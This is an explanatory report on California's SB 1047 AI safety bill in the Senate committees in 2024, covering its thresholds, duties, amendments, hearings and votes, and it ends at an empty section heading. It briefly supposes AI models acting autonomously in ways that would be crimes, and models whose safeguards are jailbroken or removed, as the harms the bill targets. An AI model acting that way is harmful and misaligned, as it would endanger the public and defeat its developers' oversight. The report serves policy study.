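# SB 1047 in the California Senate's Governmental Organization and Appropriations Committees, April to May 2024

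## The bill and its route through the Senate

Scott Wiener, a Democratic senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in the California Legislature in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to determine whether those models could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, and to keep safeguards in place unless they could rule that out. In the state Senate, the upper house, the Judiciary, Governmental Organization and Appropriations committees considered it in turn between 2 April and 16 May.

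Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February without coauthors. Senators Richard Roth and Henry Stern had joined by 8 April, and Susan Rubio apparently followed by 10 May, when LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, listed four Democratic authors. Three outside groups sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is an organisation that promotes a bill and often helps to write it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation. Encode Justice is a youth movement that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was worried about market power and argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. This partly explains why a safety bill also contained rules on prices and a plan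 for a public computing cluster.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill left the Judiciary Committee in the form the Legislature printed on 8 April (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024). Its duties applied only to a "covered model". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or if its training was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with that much computing power in 2024. Without the second test, a later model trained with more efficient methods could have matched a covered one while staying below the computing threshold.

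The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), cites Wiener's statement that no model on the market met the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the largest used about a tenth of that. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting rules. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Committee staff did not go that far, but they found the bill's second test unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

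What made a covered model dangerous in the bill's terms was a "hazardous capability": the power to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. The harms were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million or more in damage
- damage of $500 million or more from a model that acts on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
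- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A capability counted even if it emerged only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. This test was demanding because a developer had to consider what others could make the model do, as well as what it did when training ended. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, still thought the definition too narrow and wanted the $500 million figures removed, partly because such damage was hard to estimate in preliminary testing.

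### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out the model having, or coming close to having, a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. The amendments of 16 April renamed the resulting status a "limited duty exemption", as the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. One ground for this finding was that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than a model that already had a positive determination or a smaller one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then certified the basis for its finding to a new state office, under penalty of perjury.

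A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model, but only after putting protections in place. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut down every copy in its control. It had to follow federal and state guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that named the tests it would run and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained, training could not start.

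The industry coalition called this a catch-22 because a developer needs to train a model to test it, yet could not train it without first declaring it safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff answered that the coalition had misread the text, which required a developer only to determine whether it could make the finding. The staff were right about the wording, but they also thought most developers would probably be unable to make the finding before training. Frontier models would therefore usually have needed the full set of protections rather than qualifying for the early exemption.

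The bill called for tests after training. A developer whose model passed could make its positive determination at that point and certify it. A developer whose model did not pass could still release it, but had to take reasonable measures to stop people from using the model, or a version derived from it, to cause one of the listed harms. The developer also had to make the model's actions traceable, as far as reasonably possible, to the model and its user. At this stage too, the bill prohibited commercial or public release while an unreasonable risk remained.

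The obligations continued while the model lacked a positive determination. Every year, its developer had to certify compliance, with the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol would fail. Developers of all covered models had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that made a good-faith error in its finding before training remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

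The bill placed a smaller set of duties on companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer and its method of payment, and keep records for seven years. Operators and developers that sold access also had to publish uniform prices, a provision meant to protect start-ups from discrimination.

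### The new office, the public cluster and enforcement

The Frontier Model Division, a new office inside the California Department of Technology, would receive the certifications, protocols and incident reports. It would publish summaries of what developers certified, issue more specific safety guidance, accredit outside auditors and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Fees from developers were meant to cover its reasonable costs, but it could spend the money only after the Legislature appropriated it. The office could not license developers or approve models in advance. Wiener emphasized at the hearing that some people wanted licensing or government clearance and that the bill contained neither, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

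CalCompute was a separate project, a public cloud computing cluster to support research into the safe use of large models and widen access to computing power. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff illustrated the need with figures from the *Washington Post*: Meta aimed to buy 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, praised this part of it. The bill committed the state to little. It directed the Department of Technology to hire consultants to plan the cluster, and the whole section would take effect only if a budget act funded it.

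The committee analysis describes the bill as authorising the Attorney General to enforce it by suing, but the bill's text of 8 April is stricter, stating that an Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law "shall commence a civil action". A court could order a shutdown, award damages or, in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, order the model deleted. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. The bill also barred developers from retaliating against employees who took evidence of violations to the Attorney General.

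### The Judiciary vote

Much of the hearing on 2 April concerned these enforcement provisions. Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, pointed out that "reasonable cause" was not a defined legal standard. He also worried about joint and several liability, under which one defendant can be made to pay for the fault of all. An American company with 1 percent of the blame might owe everything if the company with the other 99 percent was overseas. He saw an apparent conflict between the protection for good-faith errors and a clause that denied protection to developers who relied on an unreasonable safety determination. He also doubted that the state could have everything running by 1 January 2025. Wiener agreed to work on all of these concerns, but rejected the claim that the bill favoured large companies over small ones.

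Dave Min, another member, argued that California pays its regulators less than the federal government does and that, with the budget under strain, the state should consider a stripped-down bill that it could carry out well. Min still voted for the bill. Roger Niello declined to support or oppose it because it left so many questions open. The count stood at 8 to 0 when the committee left the roll open for its absent chair, and the final result was 9 to 0, with two members not voting. The committee was relying on Wiener's promises when it advanced the bill, since the text printed six days later still contained every provision that Umberg had questioned.

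### Why the bill went to three committees

The Senate's Rules Committee sends each new bill to one or more policy committees according to its subject. A policy committee judges whether the state should do what the bill proposes and whether the text would achieve it, while a fiscal committee judges the cost. On 14 February the Rules Committee referred SB 1047 first to Judiciary and then to Governmental Organization, both policy committees.

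Senate Rule 12 lists each committee's subjects, and the Senate had amended it two days earlier through the California Legislature's *Senate Resolution No. 65* (2024). Judiciary's subjects include courts, privacy and consumer protection, so a bill built on civil lawsuits and liability fits there fairly easily. Governmental Organization is better known for horse racing, gambling and alcohol, but its subjects also include "state government organization". That gave it a direct claim to SB 1047, which would have created a new division within a state department and given it a dozen tasks.

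Governmental Organization had a second, less obvious claim to the bill because the same rule assigns it bills on managing public safety emergencies. The Frontier Model Division was to issue guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency and appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim one.

In the 2015–16 session, the Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization listed among its subjects bills that another committee had already considered, "for consideration of any question relating to state government". That describes this kind of second hearing almost exactly, but the 2024 rule no longer has that sentence for this committee. Rule 12 is a guide and does not bind the Rules Committee, which could also have made a case for sending the bill to Business, Professions and Economic Development, since most of the developers' duties would have gone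 into the Business and Professions Code.

The third referral, to the Appropriations Committee, involved much less discretion. The California Legislature's *Joint Rules* (2023) require a bill to go to the fiscal committee of each house if it would appropriate money, cause substantial state spending, substantially change state revenue, or cut spending by removing a state function. According to California Globe, the Legislature's lawyers, the Office of Legislative Counsel, decide whether a bill meets this test and mark it accordingly. They marked SB 1047 as fiscal although it appropriated nothing, which suggests they expected the state's new duties to cost money. The bill also widened a crime by requiring certifications under penalty of perjury. That made it a "state-mandated local program", which Senate rules also send to Appropriations.

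The table covers the bill's progress from its first committee vote to its last vote in the Senate. The dates come from LegiScan and the vote totals from its roll-call page, *Votes* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Judiciary passes the bill, subject to amendments | 9–0, 2 not voting |
| 8 April | Amended text with Judiciary's changes | |
| 16 April | Author's amendments, before the second policy hearing | |
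| 23 April | Governmental Organization passes the bill | 11–0, 5 not voting |
| 30 April | Author's amendments, before the fiscal hearing | |
| 6 May | Appropriations places the bill on its suspense file, the holding list for costly bills | 7–0 |
| 16 May | Appropriations passes the bill as amended | 5–0, 2 not voting |

The full Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version on 29 September, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes as "much narrower" and centred on transparency.

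## How the text changed in April

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that the Legislature printed SB 1047 three times in April, on the 8th, the 16th and the 30th. Wiener made the most important changes on 16 April, a week before the bill's second policy hearing. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows them as struck and added words. On 8 May the industry coalition wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee about "recent amendments". SIIA (2024), a software trade association and one of the ten signatories, published the letter. The coalition gave no dates for the amendments, but every change it listed was absent from the 8 April text and present in the 16 April text.

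The 8 April version, which carried the Senate Judiciary Committee's changes, made few substantive changes to the bill. It reworded the definition of an AI model and dropped the words "in 2024" from the main computing threshold. Readers could have taken those words to limit the threshold to models trained that year.

The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) lists further action on the bill on 30 April, after the Governmental Organization hearing. That day's amendments did not change the bill's core provisions. When the Assembly amended the bill on 5 June, the California Legislature printed the changes against the existing text, which still had the 16 April definitions of a covered model, a hazardous capability and a limited duty exemption, and the same duties before training.

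### From determination to exemption

The main change replaced the "positive safety determination" with the "limited duty exemption". The table sets out the two definitions, and its last row gives the rule on seeking either one before training. A derivative model is a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software.

| | Positive safety determination (8 April) | Limited duty exemption (16 April) |
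|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A determination that the developer makes | An exemption that applies to the model |
| Eligible models | Covered models that are not derivative models | The same |
| Standard | The developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger | The same |
| What counts as danger | The model has a hazardous capability or may come close to having one | The same |
| Allowances | A reasonable margin for safety, and possible modifications after training | The same |
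| Before training | The developer "shall determine" whether it can make the finding | The developer "may determine" whether the model qualifies |

In both versions, a developer that made and certified the finding before training did not have to prepare a shutdown capability or a safety and security protocol, test the finished model, add safeguards before release, or certify compliance every year. It still had to report safety incidents, publish its prices if it sold access to the model, and leave employees free to contact the Attorney General.

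A developer without the finding had to meet all of those duties. It had to send the division its protocol, put senior staff in charge of carrying it out, review it every year and submit any revision within 10 business days. If a developer qualified only after testing the trained model, its certification had to include the test methods and results.

### Was there a difference?

The coalition called the change "a distinction without a difference". It argued that the new definition mirrored the old one and that a developer without the exemption faced the same requirements as before. It was right about the definition. The drafters even left the old term, which the bill no longer defined, in the clause on testing after training.

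The coalition was less accurate about the duties. Under the 8 April text, a developer that skipped the determination would have broken the law even if it had adopted every protection. From 16 April, a developer could adopt the protections without first considering, before training, whether its model was safe enough to qualify. This weakened the coalition's earlier catch-22 complaint. The coalition still opened its May letter by saying that the bill required a positive safety determination before training, which had not been true even of the 8 April text.

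Few developers would have gained much from the new choice. The Judiciary Committee's staff had expected most of them to be unable to make the finding before training, and a developer that can't make the finding saves little by not having to check whether it can.

Wiener also increased the burden on developers without the exemption. The 16 April text added a general duty, both before training and before release, to take "other measures that are reasonably necessary" to prevent or manage hazardous capabilities. A developer's testing procedure now had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models after training or to create another covered model. The new text also put the annual certification under penalty of perjury, which the 8 April text had not done. The coalition mentioned the new testing requirement elsewhere in its letter but did not connect it to its claim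 that the consequences of failing to qualify were unchanged.

Supporters mainly defended the exemption itself. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an essay written after the June amendments, argues that the exemption handled false positives well, meaning harmless models that the bill would otherwise treat as dangerous. On this view, a developer whose model was less capable than others already known to lack hazardous capabilities only had to point that out.

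This is a good answer for developers who follow others, but the process was harder than it suggests. A follower had to predict its model's benchmark scores and general capability before training, and certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer building the most capable model yet would have had no stronger model to compare its model with. The exemption also did not last. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, includes proposed amendments to eliminate it.

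### The other changes of 16 April

Wiener narrowed the "covered guidance" that developers had to follow. The 8 April definition included guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards agency), industry best practices, and standards that were either set by standard-setting organisations or generally recognised by academic or nonprofit experts. The new definition dropped both kinds of standards and limited the rest to what was relevant to the safety risks of potentially hazardous models. But under the new general duty, developers still had to consider guidance from standard-setting organisations when deciding which other measures were necessary.

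The bill that Wiener introduced in February had no protection for good-faith errors, but one had been added by the time the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill in April. At that hearing, Umberg pointed out that the protection seemed to conflict with the clause on unreasonable safety determinations. The 16 April text resolved the conflict by stating that a determination based on a good-faith error was not unreasonable if the developer reported the error under the existing rule. The 30-day reporting deadline still limited the protection, so a developer that discovered a mistake six months after release could not have used it.

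The 8 April version of the bill required the Attorney General to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. The 16 April version let the Attorney General choose whether to sue after finding a violation. It removed the phrase "reasonable cause", which Umberg had criticised, but did not explain what a finding required. Wiener also amended the bill to expressly allow courts to award punitive damages, which serve to punish and deter rather than to compensate the people harmed. The coalition acknowledged the new discretion but argued that punitive damages made its concerns about penalties worse.

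Wiener also deleted the clause that made defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, probably because Umberg had objected to it at the April hearing and Wiener had promised to address the objection. Affiliated companies could still be held jointly liable, but only if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate a court order or the recovery of penalties.

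A smaller edit concerned the model jury instructions that the division was to draft. In the 8 April version, these were for lawsuits by people injured by an AI model's hazardous capability. This wording suggested that injured people would bring their own lawsuits, even though the bill's enforcement section provided only for suits by the Attorney General. From 16 April, the instructions were for cases about violations of the developers' duties, and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, could decline to adopt them.

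The definition of a safety incident became more specific. In the 8 April text, one type of incident was a model engaging on its own in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The 16 April text added that the behaviour had to materially increase the risk of someone or something using a hazardous capability. In its May letter, the coalition quoted the phrase without this addition and complained that the bill did not define "unsafe", though the addition had largely resolved that complaint by tying the behaviour to a defined risk. The phrase was gone by the time the Assembly amended the bill in June.

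The amendments required a developer to set up an internal process for employees to report anonymously that the company was breaking the law or had made false or materially misleading statements about its safety protocol. The developer had to update the employee on its response at least monthly, and share the reports at least quarterly with directors and officers who had no conflict of interest. The coalition objected, correctly, that the monthly updates had no end date and might have to continue after the company had fixed the problem, but this would have been easy to fix in the text.

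The amendments also gave the Frontier Model Division until 1 July 2026 to issue guidance on the technical thresholds and benchmarks for deciding whether a model was covered, and whether it was exempt because it scored below a model that was already exempt or plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The division then had to review the guidance at least every 24 months. Since Umberg had understood the bill to require a working system by 1 January 2025, developers might have had to apply these tests for 18 months without the guidance.

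### An example: a $100 million model

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spend $100 million, excluding labour, on developing it. That is twice the bill's computing threshold, so the bill covers the model whatever its benchmark scores. Training would take about 23 days on the smallest computing cluster within the bill's definition, if the cluster ran constantly at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. If the company rented the cluster, its operator would have to record the company's identity, payment details and internet addresses.

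Under the 16 April text, the company may first look for an exemption. If it expects the model to be the most capable yet and cannot rule out a hazardous capability, it must secure the model, prepare for a full shutdown, write and submit its safety protocol, and meet the other duties before training begins. The company cannot start training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remains.

After training, the company tests the model. If the company can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability based on the results, with the required safety margin, it certifies the results under penalty of perjury and gains the exemption. Otherwise, it may release the model only if reasonable safeguards against catastrophic misuse are in place and no unreasonable risk remains.

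Without an exemption, the company's chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign a certification of compliance every year. Since 16 April, the bill has also made the certification subject to prosecution for perjury. In California, perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false, so an honest misjudgment about the model would not be enough. The coalition still had reason to worry about how much certainty the finding required, because "reasonably exclude the possibility" is a high standard for an untrained or newly trained model.

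If the Attorney General sued and won, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the development cost, or $10 million, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent, or $30 million, for a later one. The court could also award damages, including punitive damages, for which the bill set no limit. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether two failures in the same year would count as one violation or two.

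The April bill had no cost threshold, so the $100 million affects only the penalties here. A company that did the same training for $10 million would have had the same duties, with maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. On 5 June the Assembly added a cost threshold, so the bill covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The model in this example would probably not have been covered, since its entire cost excluding labour only equals the threshold.

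### The dispute over the wording

The coalition predicted costs to the state in the tens of millions of dollars and argued that much of the bill was too vague to follow. In particular, it said developers had little way of knowing what the similar-performance test meant in practice. It also repeated its objection that model size was a poor measure of danger. The guidance due in 2026 would have helped clarify the test, but it could not have fixed the problem with size because the division had no power to bring small but dangerous models under the law. The Assembly's June amendments removed the performance test, which suggests that the complaint about uncertainty had some force.

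The coalition made a similar complaint about the standard for an exemption, asking how close to a hazardous capability was too close and what made a margin for safety reasonable. The April text did not specify either. In June the Assembly replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The change made the standard easier to meet but did not define the margin.

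The coalition also objected to the rule that counted capabilities brought out by outside experts. It likened the experts' modifications to jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The comparison is only partly fair, because a developer that tested only the unmodified model could miss what a thief, or anyone who downloaded an open model, could turn it into. But the rule set no limit on how much work the experts could put in, so a model might have counted as hazardous because of capabilities that came mostly from their additional training. In June the Assembly partly addressed this by no longer treating a model as derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original.

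The most serious dispute was over open-source release. The coalition argued that developers could not publish their models freely if they had to be able to shut them down and might be liable for uses beyond their control. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an undated explainer from the bill's supporters, says that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. It adds that Wiener was working with developers to keep the tests from being burdensome.

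Both sides had a point, because they were describing different models. The shutdown duty did not apply to models with an exemption, as supporters said. For other models, the April text required the ability to shut down copies in the possession of "a person", without specifying whose. This could mean only copies on the developer's machines, or those of everyone who had downloaded the model. In June, the Assembly narrowed the duty to copies held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster.

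Another clause was more difficult for open models. It required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards periodically, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot easily stop them. The word "reasonably" was open to interpretation, but a cautious lawyer might well have advised against releasing such a model openly.

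The coalition also argued that incident reporting would force open-source developers to monitor every downstream use, but the reporting clause included no duty to look for incidents. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or of facts that gave them reason to believe it had occurred. The developer of an open model would still have had to decide which reports from strangers were credible enough to start the 72-hour period.

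The coalition pointed out that several companies might "operate" the same computing cluster: the owner of the machines, the owner of the software that ran them, and the customer running its own part of the system. The bill left this unclear because it defined a cluster but not its operator. Operators also had to assess whether a customer intended to deploy a covered model on the cluster, although the duty began when the customer used enough computing power to *train* one. A customer could train a model on one cluster and deploy it on another, so the assessment might have missed the training that triggered it.

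The coalition wanted California to wait for NIST to finish its safety standards, and argued that separate state rules would confuse developers. The supporters' explainer notes that many leading developers already tested their models and disclosed safety information, and that Biden's executive order and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House called for similar steps. The April bill also drew on federal work by requiring developers without an exemption to follow relevant NIST guidance. But unclear wording was a more serious problem in the bill than in the voluntary commitments, because a company could revise a commitment that proved unworkable, while under SB 1047 it risked a lawsuit and a penalty based on the cost of its model.

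## The Governmental Organization hearing of 23 April

The log in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates the Governmental Organization Committee staff's analysis of the bill to 19 April, three days after Wiener's latest amendments and four days before the hearing. The analysis, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), is mostly explanatory. The staff described the bill, gave a long account of other AI policies and quoted both sides, but proposed no changes.

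### What the staff emphasised

The staff started with the definition of artificial intelligence. They wanted the dozens of AI bills moving through the Legislature to use the same one, as the Legislature had arranged for "social media platform" a few years before. They compared wording from California's privacy regulator, Congress, NIST, the European Union and the OECD, then presented a definition that the two Senate policy committees had worked out with Wiener and others. It covers any engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That would probably include an email spam filter, so in practice the bill's reach depended on its computing threshold.

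The staff stressed how high that threshold was. They wrote that only a handful of organisations could afford so much computing power, and that the "level of potential carnage" required for a capability to count as hazardous was substantial. They did not discuss the Judiciary staff's doubts about the similar-performance test, and left the criticism to a letter from the bill's opponents. The letter still quoted the main threshold with the words "in 2024", which Wiener had removed on 8 April.

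The staff raised no questions about the new state division, although it was the main reason the bill had come to this committee. They listed the division's tasks without discussing whether the Department of Technology could carry them out, how many people the division would need or who would lead it. They gave the most space to its role in AI emergencies. Under existing law, the Governor can proclaim a state of emergency for cyberterrorism, sudden energy shortages and other conditions too large for a single city or county to control. A severe AI incident might well have qualified without SB 1047, in which case the bill would have given the Governor advice but no new power.

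The staff also explained how computing clusters work and compared CalCompute with the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft and with the computing resources of CERN, the European physics laboratory. They did not estimate CalCompute's size or cost.

The list of related legislation had 15 entries, four of them by Bill Dodd, the committee's chair. Dodd's SB 313 of 2023 would have set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Technology, but the Senate Appropriations Committee had held it on the suspense file. That was a warning for Wiener, because SB 1047 proposed another AI office in the same department and would go to the same committee next.

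Forty-three organisations, including the three sponsors, had registered support and 12 had registered opposition, up from 41 and nine in Judiciary's analysis. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups and small technology companies, but they also included a district council of iron workers. The opponents were mainly trade associations. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce was a new supporter, which put it at odds with the California Chamber of Commerce. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group was a new opponent. The staff named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as makers of current frontier models, but none appeared on either list.

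### The February hearing on AI

The committee had already held an informational hearing on AI on 21 February, jointly with the budget subcommittee that covers state administration. The committee staff's background paper, *California at the Forefront* (2024), built on Newsom's September 2023 executive order on the state government's use of AI and focused on how public agencies could use the technology ethically. It warned that AI could reflect and amplify human biases, that malicious users could do harm with it, and that models could develop unintended capabilities that people could misuse.

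Only the last of these warnings was close to the subject of SB 1047. The bill was one of 40 measures in the paper, and most of the others dealt with narrower uses of AI, such as political advertising, insurance claims, teaching and digital copies of performers. One resolution urged the federal government to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It went further in its aim than Wiener's bill but would not have been binding.

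### Wiener and the sponsors make their case

The hearing on 23 April began without a quorum, so Dodd opened it as a subcommittee and took testimony first. Wiener told Dodd and Scott Wilk, the Republican vice chair, that it was "good to hang out with the two of you", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Dodd soon left to present a bill to another committee, and Wilk chaired most of the testimony.

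Wiener first listed the amendments he had made since the Judiciary hearing. He said he had deleted the clause on joint and several liability because existing law already provided for it and he did not want the bill to seem to override that law. He added that he did not intend to remove such liability and that the ordinary rules would still apply. By his account, the deletion did not address Umberg's worry that one company might have to pay for another's fault.

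Wiener mainly argued that Congress would not act. He said it had passed nothing on social media or data privacy despite years of bipartisan support, and that an executive order was not enough because a president could revoke it "in a heartbeat". President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. Wiener also argued that people would adopt AI widely only if they trusted it, and said that two of the most cited researchers in machine learning supported the bill.

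Wiener told the committee that a covered model would cost over $100 million to train, an estimate that the bill did not set as a condition. To show the danger, he cited an AI model that in 2022 had generated tens of thousands of new toxins as dangerous as the worst known nerve agents. SB 1047 would probably not have covered that model, since by his own account no existing model had reached the bill's computing threshold.

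Each witness had two minutes. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, spoke only about market power. Olle argued that computing capacity is the main factor in who can develop AI, and that a handful of companies control it. As evidence, Olle cited a British official's concern about more than 90 partnerships and investments that led back to Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Olle said the bill would establish CalCompute, a computing cluster that would let academics build large systems for public benefit, on the model of California's earlier investment in stem cell research. Establishing the cluster, however, depended on a later budget.

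Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, spoke about catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Gandhi said that young people would live longest with the consequences of today's decisions, and that governments had already failed them on climate change, gun violence and mental health.

Three more people registered support without giving full testimony: Lea-Ann Tratten for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, and Ari Kagan, a start-up founder who was advising on the bill.

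### The Chamber's objections

Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce gave the only full testimony against the bill. He was standing in for a colleague who was busy in another committee. Dylan Hoffman of TechNet, a technology trade group, registered opposition, agreed with the Chamber's comments and said he looked forward to working on amendments.

Golombek's argument was close to the one CalChamber (2024) published on 5 April, which called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible and the subject a federal matter. Wiener addressed Golombek's objections partly in his opening speech and partly in a later reply to a committee member, rather than rebutting them point by point.

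Golombek first objected that developers could not work with terms as vague as "covered model", "hazardous capability" and "positive safety determination", the last of which Wiener had replaced a week earlier. Wiener replied that leading companies already tested their models, including by "red teaming", in which outsiders try to make a model behave dangerously, and that he wanted every company to do this in a reasonable way. That is a fair answer to the claim that the testing was impractical, but it does not settle the complaint about terms, because a company can test a model without having to certify under penalty of perjury that it has reasonably excluded a hazardous capability.

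Golombek then objected that the bill held developers liable for failing to block every conceivable harmful use, even when someone else had jailbroken the model. Wiener replied in general terms that he was not asking for perfection and that nobody could reduce the risk to zero. The bill did require only reasonable safeguards. But Wiener did not say what would happen to a developer if a determined user defeated those safeguards, which was the case that worried the Chamber.

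Golombek and Wiener disagreed about what the federal government was already doing. Golombek said it was acting and that California should let NIST's AI Safety Institute finish its work before considering protocols based on its standards. Wiener had discussed Congress and executive orders in his opening but did not mention the institute. He could have answered that the bill already relied on NIST guidance, so California could have used the institute's work as it came out.

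Golombek also warned that compliance costs and liability would discourage innovation, and said that many of the Chamber's nearly 15,000 members were small businesses. Wiener had said earlier that several start-ups supported the bill, including Imbue, which expected to be subject to it. Golombek's most original argument was that the bill could hold back companies building AI to protect Californians from dangerous models developed elsewhere. Wiener did not respond to this argument, and no senator asked him to.

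### Archuleta, Wilk and Dodd

Only three members spoke about the bill. Bob Archuleta, a Democrat, said that his biggest concern was safety and security, and asked whether developers were taking security "to the next level". He could have meant protecting models from thieves or protecting the public from models, and Wiener answered the second question. He described red teaming and said that if a test showed a model might shut down the power grid, its developer should take steps to prevent that. He also repeated his point from Judiciary that he had chosen not to propose licensing or government approval. Archuleta seemed satisfied, and later moved the bill.

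Wilk then explained why he had changed his position. He said he had abstained in Judiciary because "a lot of this is over our heads", but had since been reading about AI and had found both great benefits and great dangers. He accepted Wiener's argument that somebody had to act if the federal government would not, and said he would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation".

This was a gain for Wiener, whose coauthors were all Democrats. But Wilk cited the danger of AI and the lack of federal action as his reasons. He did not say that the amendments had persuaded him or that he now thought the bill's definitions would work.

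Dodd, who had returned by then, said that the state needed guardrails, thanked Wiener for the amendments and recommended an aye vote.

### Questions nobody asked

Nobody asked about the bill's cost to the state or the design of the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener mentioned only once, while listing his amendments. Nobody raised the division's staffing, fees or emergency role, or Umberg's doubts about the timetable.

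The committee did ask such questions about other bills. Later the same morning, Senator Ben Allen presented SB 1436, which would have created a modest board to oversee tax administration. Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh asked why the state needed another entity during a budget shortfall, and Richard Roth suggested that oversight hearings might work better. Members also questioned Josh Becker about SB 942, a bill on labelling AI-generated content, more closely than they had questioned Wiener. Brian Jones asked whether it would cover photo filters on popular apps.

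One reason may be that SB 1047 came first, before most members had arrived, and the committee did not reopen the discussion when they did. Labels on images are also easier to question than computing thresholds, as Wilk's remark about his colleagues suggests.

### The vote

Once the committee had a quorum and had heard most of its other bills, Dodd called the roll on SB 1047. It received seven votes, two short of a majority of the committee's 16 members. Dodd put the bill on call, which keeps a vote open for absent members. When he reopened the roll at the end of the hearing, the total rose to 11 and the bill passed.

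LegiScan records 11 votes in favour, none against and five members absent. Its summary does not name the members who voted or were absent, and the CalMatters transcript notes only that the secretary called the roll. Archuleta, Wilk and Dodd were very probably among the 11, since all three had signalled their support.

The numbers match the committee's size. The transcript names 16 members in the roll call on another bill that day: Dodd, Wilk, Archuleta, Jones, Ochoa Bogh, Roth, Marie Alvarado-Gil, Angelique Ashby, Steven Bradford, Steven Glazer, Janet Nguyen, Steve Padilla, Anthony Portantino, Susan Rubio, Kelly Seyarto and Lola Smallwood-Cuevas. The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *2023–24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists 15, omitting Alvarado-Gil, who had presumably left the committee by the time staff compiled it.

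Calling the five "absent" is misleading, because every member of the committee voted on something that day. Just before Dodd reopened the roll on SB 1047, the committee passed its consent calendar, a group of uncontroversial bills, by 16 votes to none. Some of the five may have left for their party's caucus meeting, which Dodd was trying to finish in time for. Others may have withheld their votes on purpose, as Wilk did on Allen's tax bill when he said he would be "laying off" it. The committee sent SB 1047 to Appropriations without requiring any amendments.

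## Cost estimates and the Appropriations suspense file

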